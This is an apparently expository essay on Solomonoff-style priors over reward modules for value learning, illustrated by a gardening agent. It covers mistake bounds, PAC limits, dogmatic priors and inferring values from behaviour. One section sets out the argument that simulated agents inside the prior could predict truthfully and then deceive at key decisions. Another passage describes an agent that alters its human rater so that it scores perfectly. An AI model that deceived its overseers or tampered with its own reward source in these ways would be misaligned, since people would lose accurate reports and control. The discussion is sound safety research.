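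A time limit removes the uncertainty. The learner might stop every program after 2ⁿ steps on a history of *n* turns and use the default reward if the program has not answered by then. Every module in the class is then computable, and a program can list them all. However, the class leaves out computable modules that need more time. Some will always be missing, because reversing the answers of the time-limited programs, as in the table above, gives a computable module that is not among them. A higher limit only changes which modules are missing. Giving each program its own limit does not work either, because another program would have to calculate that limit, and the designer would need to know that this second program halts. Leike also discusses priors that reduce a program's weight according to its running time instead of cutting the program off.

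Solomonoff's theory of prediction avoids the missing list by admitting **semicomputable functions**. For reward modules, this means treating whatever a program prints as a series of guesses. The learner starts from 0, keeps the highest guess so far and caps it at 1. Every program then defines a lower semicomputable module with rewards between 0 and 1, even if it prints nothing, so the list of all programs is also a list of all such modules. The diagonal argument no longer works because a lower semicomputable module can't lower a reward it has already given. To reverse a program's answer, D would have to start with a high reward when the program's guess is low, and then lower it if the guess rises.

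This class contains every computable module with rewards between 0 and 1, but it omits the opposites of some of its noncomputable members, including the opposite of the halting module. The agent also has only lower bounds on the values of its actions. If the current bounds are 0.6 for digging and 0.5 for currants, currants may still turn out to have the higher value. The class of limit computable modules would include the missing opposites, but the designer would then need a list of the programs whose guesses settle, and a diagonal argument rules that out too.

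| Class | Computable modules left out | Type of module | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-halting programs only | none | computable | no program can list the class |
| All programs, with a default reward | none | limit computable | stuck programs affect choices through the default |
| All programs, with a time limit | those that need longer | computable | the designer has to pick a limit |
| Lower semicomputable, rewards from 0 to 1 | none with rewards in that range | lower semicomputable | some modules lack opposites, and the agent has only lower bounds |

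### Dependence on the universal machine

Moving from one universal machine *U* to another, *V*, adds at most the length of an interpreter to the shortest program for a module. This gives the invariance theorem, in which the constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on the module:

$$|K_U(R) - K_V(R)| \le c$$

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an online essay, illustrates the interpreter with a made-up programming language called python^10, in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except in quoted text. But Python has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as a program. Typing those four letters ten times each gives access to all of ordinary Python and adds about forty characters to the program. If every module includes those extra characters, their effect cancels out when Bayes' rule rescales the weights.

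The constant does not cancel if the machine gives one particular module a very short program. Take an ordinary machine *U* and build a machine *V* on which the one-bit program 0 computes Lawn, while any program that starts with 1 does what the rest of it would do on *U*. *V* is universal, and no module is more than one bit longer on *V* than on *U*. But Lawn has at least half of the weight on *V*. If the shortest program for Harvest has 50 bits on *U*, it has 51 on *V*, and the prior odds are around 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of Lawn. Each Saturday with compost multiplies the odds of Harvest against Lawn by nine, so Harvest becomes more probable than Lawn after sixteen such Saturdays. Until then the gardener mostly serves the wrong goal. Leike points out that, in general, the constant can be so large that no finite-time guarantee holds across all machines.

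Leike describes an attempt by Markus Müller to single out a natural machine. Müller looked for a stable average over all universal machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, and found that no such average exists. Another idea is to require short interpreters between the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine, but as Leike notes, this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

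The invariance theorem also has an awkward consequence for values in particular. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a program for 1 − R can run a program for R and subtract the answer from 1. K(R) and K(1 − R) therefore differ by only a few bits, so a goal and its exact opposite start with broadly similar weights. If the weights of every such pair were exactly equal, the average reward of any history would be

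$$\tfrac{1}{2}R(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - R(h)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Armstrong and colleagues point out that two learning processes with the same average reward function assign the same value to any given policy. An agent whose average reward function is constant would therefore have no reason to prefer any action. When the prior's weights are slightly unequal, the agent's first preferences come from how long the programs happen to be on the chosen machine.

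Evidence then has to distinguish the goal from its opposite, and human behaviour may not do so. Another essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, observes that complexity can shift between a person's reward module and her planner (the map from that module to her behaviour), apparently without making the pair more complex.

### The dogmatic prior

A bad choice of universal machine can permanently harm an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy π, meaning a rule that gives an action for each history, they build a universal prior under which AIXI follows π unless the expected reward from doing so is already very low.

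They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ of environments. They then define a new environment ν that behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so their rescaled weights stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, since Leike and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. As long as the value of following π is greater than ε, AIXI never departs from it.

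With ε = 0.01, ν has a share of 0.990, and the agent would stick to a policy worth 0.02 even if a perfect alternative were available. Leike gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, the agent earns an average of 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of *m* turns. They base it on a machine whose programs begin with *m* random bits, which scramble the agent's *m* actions before the environment receives them. Every policy then has the same expected value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

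A pure predictor can recover from a bad choice of machine, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, and the bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so under the dogmatic prior it never learns that the actions it avoids would not have led to anything terrible.

Requiring short interpreters would not exclude all such machines. By Leike's count, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The number of extra bits needed to run the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one depends mainly on the complexity of π and ε and on the length of the ordinary machine's shortest description of itself. A simple policy π, such as doing nothing, adds few bits.

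Leike and Hutter's theorem is about priors over environments, but the construction can also work for reward modules. Each module *R* gets a partner that agrees with *R* on all histories that follow π and returns 0 on all others. The partners share a total weight of 1/(1+ε), in the same proportions as the originals, which keep the remaining ε/(1+ε). If *R* and its partner give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, those observations don't change the split between partners and originals. The same calculation then applies, and the agent keeps to π as long as π is worth more than ε.

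A value learner is more likely than AIXI to break that condition, since it can get evidence about an action without trying it. The owner can tell the gardener what she thinks of digging up the lawn before it does so. If she would answer differently under *R* than under its partner, her answer shifts weight between them. But if π never involves asking, and she never brings it up, the gardener stays stuck on π.

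### Programs that contain agents

The dogmatic prior comes from a badly chosen machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the universal prior may be dangerous even without such a choice. The argument concerns prediction and goes roughly as follows.

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes. The universal prior takes no account of running time, so such programs can have considerable weight however slow they are.
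2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve. They discover that their physics is simple and infer that someone elsewhere may be using a universal prior that includes their universe.
3. Each program also specifies which part of its universe to read out as a prediction. The inhabitants work out which parts are likely and take control of them.
4. They make accurate predictions for as long as it takes to gain weight, and then give false ones when an important decision depends on them.

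*response to what does the universal prior actually look like* tells a story, which its author calls not particularly realistic, about a civilisation that finds that a 22-state Turing machine may describe all of its physics. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The essay estimates that about 16 bytes could specify the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading out predictions, and gives 10 to 1000 bytes as a reasonable range.

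The inhabitants can also concentrate their influence on the cases that matter to them. The essay guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine on which the inhabitants' own universe is simple, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would multiply their influence there by between 10⁹ and 10¹², which is equivalent to shortening a program by 30 to 40 bits.

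The main reply is that a program that predicts correctly up to some point and then changes must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, so the one that keeps predicting correctly should have more weight. The essay answers that the program only has to specify a simulated universe, because the change follows from the aims of beings who evolve there.

That answers the reply as stated, but it doesn't show that the simulations would get more weight in the prior. A program that models our universe directly has to specify our physics and the place in our universe where the data come from. A program that relies on a simulation has to specify another universe and a place in it to read from, and the inhabitants of that universe must then find it worthwhile to use enormous computing resources to simulate ours. The essay's figures are guesses. A difference of a few dozen bits between the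 two programs could decide which gets more weight, and nobody knows how to write either one.

The same argument applies to reward modules. A program could simulate a universe and return whatever reward its inhabitants choose for a given history. They could agree with the owner about compost and currants for years, then give a high reward to a history that serves their own aims. This would be harder to detect than a false prediction, because a program that predicts falsely loses weight when the next observation contradicts it, whereas a value learner may never observe the true reward, even after the agent has acted on a false one. A time limit would exclude most of these programs, because simulating a universe for long enough to produce intelligent life takes an enormous number of steps.

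## What can be learned when rewards are observed

A value learner's task is easiest when it sees the true reward of every history it encounters. Suppose each gardening season is a complete history, and at the end the owner truthfully tells the gardener whether it was good (1) or bad (0). The gardener predicts each answer beforehand. Its predictions will sometimes be wrong, but we can put an upper limit on how often.

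### A limit on the number of mistakes

The gardener can predict the owner's answers by weighted vote. Each module starts with its prior weight, and the weights add up to at most one. Each season, the gardener groups the remaining modules by the reward they assign to that season and predicts the reward whose group has the larger total weight. After the owner gives her answer, the gardener discards the modules that assigned the other reward. This is Bayes' rule for modules that predict her answer with certainty, except that the gardener doesn't rescale the weights.

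Let *W* be the total surviving weight. When the gardener makes a mistake, at least half of *W* was behind the wrong answer, so at least half of *W* disappears. After *m* mistakes, *W* is at most 2⁻ᵐ. The true module R* never votes for a wrong answer, so its weight w(R*) is still part of *W*:

$$w(R^*) \le W \le 2^{-m}, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w(R^*)}$$

If the true module has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the gardener makes at most 20 mistakes, however many seasons go by. Under the universal prior, the gardener makes at most K(R*) mistakes, where K(R*) is the length of the module's shortest program. These limits hold wherever the histories come from, even if someone picks each season to mislead the gardener.

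Voting is much better than trying the modules one at a time. A gardener that trusts the first module on its list until it fails, then the second, and so on, could make 999,999 mistakes before it reaches the millionth. If the millionth module is right and the *i*-th module has a weight proportional to 1/i², a gardener that follows the weighted vote makes at most 40 mistakes.

The same limit holds for rewards with more than two values if the gardener predicts the weighted median. If the true reward is higher than the median, every module that predicted the median or less was wrong. Those modules hold at least half of the surviving weight, so at least half of it is removed. The same argument applies in reverse if the true reward is lower.

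The proof requires realisability. If the true module has zero weight, the limit is infinite. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise calls it necessary to assume that the hypothesis class contains the correct hypothesis.

The true module must also stay fixed. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, study a game in which an adversary may change the target function as long as the answers so far still fit some function in the class. Any finite set of rewards fits some lookup table, so an owner who made up her answers could contradict the gardener every season and still be consistent with a computable module. After *m* contradictions, any module that fits has weight at most 2⁻ᵐ, so its limit on mistakes is at least *m*, and the gardener can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

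### Answers that are partly random

A tired owner might call a good season bad. In the vote, one such mistake would permanently eliminate the true module. The learner can avoid this by using hypotheses that assign each answer a probability, as Solomonoff's prior does for sequences of symbols.

When the sequence is not random, the proof is short. Let pₜ be the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives, just before turn *t*, to the symbol that actually comes next. For any probability *p* above zero, 1 − p is at most −ln p. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* adds this up over all turns:

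$$\sum_t (1-p_t) \;\le\; -\sum_t \ln p_t \;=\; -\ln \prod_t p_t \;\le\; K \ln 2$$

The product of the probabilities assigned to each successive term is the probability of the whole sequence, which is at least 2^(−K) if the shortest program for the sequence has K bits. For K = 20, the error probabilities therefore add up to at most 13.9 over all time.

Ray Solomonoff proved the bound for random sequences in 1978. Let a program of *k* bits compute the probabilities *P* that really generate the sequence, and let *M* be Solomonoff's prior. Then the expected total of the squared differences between their predictions satisfies

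$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \bigl(P(0\mid \text{past}) - M(0\mid \text{past})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; k \ln\sqrt{2} + O(1)$$

The last term is a constant that depends on the universal machine. Without it, the bound for *k* = 20 is about 6.9. Each turn on which *M* is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so we should expect fewer than 700 such turns, even if the interaction never ends.

Convergence of this kind doesn't by itself limit the number of errors. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that the bound allows infinitely many errors even when a predictor that knows *P* would make only finitely many. The paper also bounds the difference between the two error counts. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the theory to any finite set of symbols, which covers an owner who gives marks out of ten.

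Another option is to turn the marks into yes/no rewards. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) considers replacing a reward of 0.7 with a reward that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The average reward stays the same, and Catt shows that a Bayesian agent can still learn to predict. Intuitively, an environment that calculates the mark, draws a 1 or 0 with the matching probability and reports only the result is an environment with yes/no rewards, so it already has positive weight in the agent's prior.

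Converting rewards to yes/no values can lose information. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1, and each later reward is then 1 with probability 1, ⅔ or ⅓ respectively. With only two reward symbols, the agent can't tell all three futures apart. Catt proves that yes/no rewards can preserve values exactly if neither the environment's behaviour nor the agent's policy depends on past rewards. Standard models such as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, meet the condition on the environment. However, his construction uses the original values to set the new rewards, so it proves that suitable rewards exist but doesn't give a learner a way to find them.

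### The cost of predicting the whole world

Solomonoff's theorem requires a stricter form of realisability than the vote does, because *P* must generate the histories as well as the rewards. A program for the weather, the soil and the insects would be far longer than one for Harvest. If it took 10,000 bits and Harvest took 50, the bound would be about 3,500, compared with 17 for Harvest alone.

In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) use film files to illustrate the problem. Telling colour films from black-and-white ones should be easy to learn, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound that holds for any inputs, however complex. If a *k*-bit program computes the right labels within some fixed, computable time limit, then the squares of Solomonoff induction's error probabilities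 on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³ log⁴ k.

The sum of the unsquared error probabilities has no such bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that over *N* inputs it can grow roughly like log *N*, even if the right label is always 0. The growth comes from programs that also predict the inputs. A program that correctly predicts an unusual run of seasons gains weight, and so has more influence when it predicts a false reward.

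An "online" version of the prior solves this by taking the inputs as given and scoring programs only on the labels, which keeps the sum of the errors bounded. The weighted vote over reward modules already works this way, so the bound on its errors depends only on the weight of the true module.

### Sample sizes for all computable modules

The mistake limit varies by module and has no maximum, because an infinite class contains modules with arbitrarily small weights. A stronger guarantee would be that a fixed number of observed rewards is enough whichever module is right.

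*Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) studies this problem for the class of all computable yes/no functions. The learner receives histories drawn independently from an unknown distribution, together with their rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a function that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new histories from the same distribution. This standard is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

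| Guarantee for the class of all computable yes/no modules | With a halting oracle | Computable learner |
|---|---|---|
| One sample size is enough for every module | no | no |
| The sample size depends only on the module, ε and δ | yes | no |
| The learner always stops, usually with an accurate answer | yes | yes |
| The learner eventually settles on a correct program | yes | no |

No single sample size is enough to learn every computable module, because the class has infinite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of histories on which its modules produce every possible pattern of rewards. The computable modules include every lookup table, so there is no largest set. For example, take 1,000 equally likely histories and toss a coin for the reward of each. After 100 samples, at least 900 histories are still unseen, and the learner can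 only guess their rewards. It will be wrong on at least 45% of newly drawn histories on average, so it must do at least that badly on some table.

**A sample size for each module.** Put all programs in a list and test the *i*-th one on

$$m(i) = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln i + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(\pi^2/6)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

samples. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of histories passes *m* tests with probability below e^(−εm). The formula makes this at most 6δ/(π²i²), and these probabilities add up to δ over the whole list. The learner outputs the first program that passes its own test. It never has to go beyond the true module, since that one always passes. With ε = δ = 0.05, it needs at most 70 samples if the first program is right and 623 if the millionth is.

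This procedure needs a halting oracle to skip programs that never halt. Soloveichik's computable learner instead runs all the tests in parallel and stops when any program passes. It always finishes, and its answer is accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. But if the right program is slow, the learner can't determine whether that program will halt, so it also starts longer tests on later programs and uses more samples than are statistically necessary.

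For every computable learner, Soloveichik constructs a computable module that simulates the learner and returns rewards that make it request more samples. With ε = δ = 0.05, for any number m, there is a distribution of histories for which the learner requests more than m samples with probability 0.8.

**Settling on a correct program.** Identification in the limit, a standard Mark Gold introduced in 1967, requires a learner to name a program after every reward and eventually keep naming the same correct one. No computable learner can do this for every computable module. Suppose one could, and that it sees the rewards of all histories in a fixed order. At any point, let *p* be the program it names. *p* can't be correct both if all further rewards are 0 and if they are all 1, so a long enough run of 0s or of 1s makes the learner change its answer. We can write a program that searches for such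 a run, adds it to the rewards so far, and repeats. This program computes a module on which the learner never stops changing its answer.

A learner with a halting oracle would succeed by naming the first program on the list that halts and gives the right reward on every history so far, because every wrong program ahead of the right one eventually fails this test.

### Computable learners for smaller classes

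If a program can list the modules in a class, as it can for those that run within a fixed time limit, a computable learner can try them in turn and make only finitely many mistakes. This again requires that the true module is in the class and stays fixed. In Kalociński and Steifer's game, the answers can follow a function outside the class, provided that at every point some member of the class matches all the answers so far. That function may be uncomputable. Kalociński and Steifer construct a listable class that an uncomputable learner can learn in this game but a computable one cannot.

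PAC learning has similar exceptions. A learner that need not be computable can learn any class with a finite VC dimension, but according to *Find a witness or shatter* (2023), Tom Sterkenburg constructed such a class that no computable learner can learn. A computable learner needs the class to have a finite "effective" VC dimension. This means that for some number *d*, a program can take any *d* + 1 histories and find a pattern of rewards for them that no module in the class produces. The paper proves that this condition is also sufficient if the learner may output functions from outside the class.

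A learner can also be computable even when the number of samples it needs is not. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) calls learning "strongly" computable only when the sample size is computable too.

*On Computable Online Learning* (2023) constructs a class that can be learned with a finite limit on mistakes, but for which no computable learner achieves the lowest possible limit. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (2024) gives a condition, again based on an effective version of a standard dimension, that holds exactly when a class has a computable learner with a known upper bound on its mistakes. So a designer who picks a narrower class still has to check that a program can learn it.

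### Convergence or computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior have answers to the complaints that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and that nobody can compute the prior, but the two answers are incompatible.

Evidence removes the difference made by the choice of universal machine. Priors from two universal machines dominate each other, so anything with positive probability under one has positive probability under the other. By a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the predictions of the normalised priors almost surely converge as the same evidence comes in. These priors are not computable, but we can use computable approximations.

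But approximations need not agree, even in the limit. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can miss different sequences. Suppose gardeners A and B both use computable prediction methods, and the owner's module always returns the opposite of what A predicts. B's class may well contain that module. If B predicts by weighted vote and the module has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, B makes at most 50 mistakes, while A is wrong every season. If the owner's module were instead built to contradict B, the reverse could happen.

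If all acceptable approximations had to give positive probability to the same sequences, they would agree in the limit. But they would also all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

Another reply is that the agent's real prior is Solomonoff's, and the approximation is only a tool for calculating with it. This works if a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, but it is hard to see what would make that true of an agent whose predictions all come from a computable procedure.

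Subjective Bayesians can accept the result. They think of a prior as a set of substantive assumptions, so they have no reason to expect every pair of priors to converge.

This last reply seems the most useful for a value learner. The module that defeats A has to simulate A, so it generally takes longer to run than A's own prediction. If the owner's values take much less computation than that, both gardeners can include her module in their classes and will learn to predict her answers. The designer then has to defend the claim that her values take little enough computation, as well as the claim that they are computable.

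### Histories the agent has not met

Even an ideal learner with the true module in its class has a problem once it starts to act, because the mistake limit applies only to errors on histories that actually occur. Two modules can assign the same rewards to every past history but different rewards to the result of a new plan.

Suppose that in forty seasons nobody has used slug poison in the garden. One surviving module is Harvest, and another is the same except that it gives −50 to any season with poison. The exception adds five bits to the program, so Harvest has 32 times as much weight. None of the forty seasons tells the two apart, so the ratio stays where the prior put it. If an ordinary season is worth 6 and Harvest gives 10 to a season with poison, the expected value of using it is

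$$\frac{32 \times 10 + 1 \times (-50)}{33} \approx 8.2$$

and the gardener puts down the poison. If the owner hates poison, the gardener has made one mistake. The limit treats it the same as a wrong prediction about a poor crop of lettuces.

The limit also doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. A gardener that is allowed 20 mistakes and has made three in forty years may make the other 17 soon after it begins to do new things. PAC guarantees have the same weakness, because they only cover accuracy on the distribution that supplied the samples. A new plan can lead to histories with zero probability under that distribution, and a function that passed every test could be wrong about all of those histories.

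The gardener could refuse any plan on which the surviving modules disagree, but then it would never do anything new. For any history it hasn't met and any computable reward, the class contains a module that fits all past rewards and gives that history that reward. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight on a bad outcome is enough to stop the gardener.

Exploration would settle the disagreements, but it is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best possible in every environment in its class. Catt's thesis includes joint work with Michael Cohen on an agent called Inq, which is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if it plans over a limited horizon. The thesis also shows that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep exploring because an option it has neglected might be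 the best one, and some options are traps.

Catt and Cohen's alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a human mentor. Mentee asks for less guidance over time and eventually does better than the mentor. In small simulated worlds with traps, it outperformed the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. Unlike those agents, Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Observations that teach the wrong values

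In a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argues that the ability to learn is a source of risk. Even if a designer has worked out exactly what counts as evidence about human values, an agent that can learn almost any utility function can learn a terrible one, because some sequence of observations would convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays could produce this sequence by flipping bits in the agent's memory. The probability is tiny but positive, so nobody can guarantee with probability one that the agent is safe for its entire lifetime.

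Suppose the gardener assumes that one reward in a hundred is misread, and the odds favor the true module over a terrible one by 2⁶⁰ to 1. Each misread reward that fits the terrible module and not the true one multiplies those odds by 1/99, so ten in a row would reverse them. If the actual probability of each misreading were 10⁻¹⁵, independent of the others, the probability of ten in a row would be 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

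There are finitely many bits, each with a positive chance of flipping, so a commenter's objection that a possible event can have probability zero does not apply here. The objection is true of a continuous range, as when someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and gets exactly 1.

Cohen does not think this makes value learning unsafe and says he would accept the risk from cosmic rays. In the long run, the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level that a competent learner should be able to handle. He uses the example to ask whether designers can aim for any formal guarantee stronger than safety in the limit.

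One reply suggests a PAC-style guarantee that the agent is probably close to optimal by a given time, though its author expects this to work only in restricted settings such as Markov decision processes. Another proposes **delegative reinforcement learning**, where the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. The advisor must never fall into a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts on its own only when it is confident enough that the advisor might have taken the same action, and it has to be more confident the longer the future it cares about. Under these assumptions, its total loss compared with the best policy has a known bound. In the garden, the agent would let the advisor decide whether to use the slug poison until it had good evidence that the advisor might use it.

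## Inferring a reward module from behaviour

Few owners score every season truthfully. Most just garden, so a value learner has to infer what they want from what they do. To do this, it needs a model of how people's wants lead to their actions, which a prior over reward programs doesn't contain.

### Reward programs make no predictions

A universal prior over reward modules is easy to describe, but it is hard for the gardener to update the weights when its camera records something.

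When Solomonoff's prior predicts a sequence, every hypothesis gives the next symbol a probability, so the next symbol tests it. A reward module returns a reward rather than a probability, so it makes no prediction that behaviour could test. If Harvest returns 10 for a Saturday of composting, that implies nothing about whether the owner will dig in compost next week. The likelihoods of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the compost example had to come from an assumption about her planner, not from the modules.

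Suppose she can either dig in compost or mow the lawn. The exponential model of choice mentioned earlier then gives

$$P(\text{compost} \mid R) = \frac{e^{R(\text{compost})}}{e^{R(\text{compost})} + e^{R(\text{mow})}}$$

The result is 0.9 if Harvest scores composting 2.2 points above mowing, 0.1 if Lawn scores it 2.2 points below, and 0.5 if Wildlife scores the two equally.

Now let the gardener also consider a contrary planner, which swaps the two probabilities so that she usually picks the option she likes less. If it gives the two planners equal weight, the likelihoods become:

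| Module | Sensible planner | Contrary planner | Even mixture, one Saturday of compost | Even mixture, two Saturdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Wildlife | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lawn | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The gardener learns nothing from the first Saturday. The second is evidence against Wildlife, because an owner who scored the two jobs equally would be less likely to choose the same job again. But the odds of Harvest against Lawn stay at their prior value of two to one as long as she keeps composting.

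Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the general problem as

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

where π is the person's policy and *p* runs over possible planners. Without the weights P(p), the left-hand side has no value.

People do make mistakes that all point the same way, even if a contrary planner seems implausible for an adult in her own garden. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, even though they understand the rule. A learner that assumed good planning would conclude that they prefer two treats. Allowing for random errors wouldn't help much, because the more often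 a child fails, the less random the errors look.

### People as programs inside the world model

AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that simulate a world with people in it. However, AIXI has no way to use those people's values, since it only adds up its own rewards. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, change the form of the hypotheses so that each person has a separate program:

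$$\tilde q = q_{env},\ \{\tilde p^{(i)},\, xy^{(i)}\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here p̃⁽ⁱ⁾ is the program for the *i*-th other agent and xy⁽ⁱ⁾ is that agent's supposed record of observations and actions. The remaining part, q_env, is everything that has no compact description as an agent. It takes in every agent's actions and returns every agent's observations.

Potapov and Rodionov make a strong assumption about planning. To keep the theory simple, they suppose that the other agents have AIXI's form, so the owner plans as well as unlimited computing power allows, and that she relies on a perfect value system. The gardener's hypothesis includes a guess at what the owner sees and does, though they concede that a precise guess is practically impossible.

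They tested parts of the idea in small simulated worlds. One test compared the lengths of two descriptions of the first agent's history, one with a second agent in it and one without. The two-agent description was longer at first because it had to include the second agent's rewards and a bigger table of how the world responds. After enough turns it became much shorter than the other, so a learner with a simplicity prior would favour it and detect the second agent. They did not compare two-agent descriptions with different guesses about the second agent's values, which a value learner would need to do.

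In another test, the first agent had to serve the second without seeing its actions or rewards. The first agent repeated one action in a given state for a while, counted how often that state recurred, and did the same for the other actions. It treated the relative frequencies as a measure of what the second agent wanted. The second agent received almost as much reward as it did when the first agent could see its rewards.

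This worked because the second agent was a program that learned to collect reward. A person who keeps going back to a slot machine she hates would produce similar counts. Potapov and Rodionov leave open what should count as an agent, and ask whether the Universe itself might have an efficient description as one, in which case their empathic agent would adopt its values. The gardener could face the same question about a stream that reliably flows into the pond.

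Sezener draws on similar material, including Solomonoff's theory of induction, Hutter's agent and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour). Sotala objects that neither inverse reinforcement learning nor Sezener's framework satisfactorily defines human values. Without such a definition, the learner can't identify which part of the predicting program is the owner's reward module just by predicting her behaviour well.

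### Asking a model of the owner

Hibbard avoids the need for a planner by having the agent ask people what they value. In the first of two stages, an agent observes people and learns the most probable model of the world, but takes no actions. Because it needs some record of actions to learn from, many separate surrogate agents talk to people, each to just one person so that none can build a model of society. In the second stage, an agent that does act uses the finished model to work out how people would rate possible futures.

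To find the owner's value for a future, the agent takes the simulated owner who has lived through it and asks her for a rating between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so she may give different answers in different runs. Her value for the future is the average answer:

$$u = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'')\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'')}$$

The sums cover the runs *z″* in which she answers within the time limit, and w(z″) is her rating. Suppose she rates a future 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 0.2, and otherwise does not answer. Her value for that future is (0.63 + 0.08)/0.9 ≈ 0.79. Hibbard averages these values over everyone on a list that the designers compile, and lets parents or guardians answer for small children.

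The designers don't have to understand how the model works, since the agent questions it in ordinary language. Recognising actions is also easier here, because the only action that matters is a reply through a known channel. The average is computable if the probabilities are computable.

The assumption about planning remains in another form, because the agent has to assume that ratings express values, and a rating is also behaviour. Hibbard cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other photograph. Many of the men readily explained why they had chosen a face they hadn't chosen. Hibbard concludes that people can't write down their own values accurately, but argues that rating large numbers of individual histories is a different task. The distinction is fair, but an accurate model of one of these men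 would also be easy to fool.

A worse difficulty arises if the agent can change the person who gives the rating. A gardener that turned the owner into someone who rates everything "1" would score perfectly. Hibbard proposes having people at one time judge outcomes at another, so that the owner as she is now rates the future in which the gardener has altered her.

### Recognising what the owner did

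Somebody has to interpret a sequence of pixels from a camera as an action, such as "she dug in the compost". The learner also needs to know what else she could have done. If the mower was broken and composting was the only job available, she would have composted with probability 1 under every module, so her composting that Saturday is no evidence for one module over another.

Michael Cohen raises this problem in *IRL in General Environments* (2019). Typical algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning assume that the world has finitely many states and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. They often don't specify how raw observations become a record of human actions, or which actions were available. Cohen argues that an AI must learn human goals without either simplification. He examines one of the simplest proposals for doing this and discusses the difficulties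 that might arise. He adds that he hadn't seen anyone who presents such methods warn that removing these simplifications could jeopardise the whole approach.

A commenter connects the problem with the AI's concepts. If the AI divides the world up in ways no human would, it will also generalise from demonstrations in ways no human would. The gardener might group the owner's movements by the angle of her elbows and learn that she values a certain elbow angle. On the days it has watched her, that could predict her behaviour as well as an interest in vegetables does.

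*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes learning the utility function of one person, the operator, from what a learned world model contains about them. A hard-coded search then looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted results. As the model improves, the AI should estimate the operator's utility function more accurately. But even with a detailed model of the operator's behaviour, the AI can't infer a utility function without some assumption about planning.

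### Whether the ideal learner is worth studying

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student working on AI safety, objected to the purpose of Cohen's exercise. He didn't think a proposal should be tested by asking whether an AIXI-like agent would be aligned, because that kind of alignment seemed doomed to him and he expected the systems people build to look nothing like AIXI.

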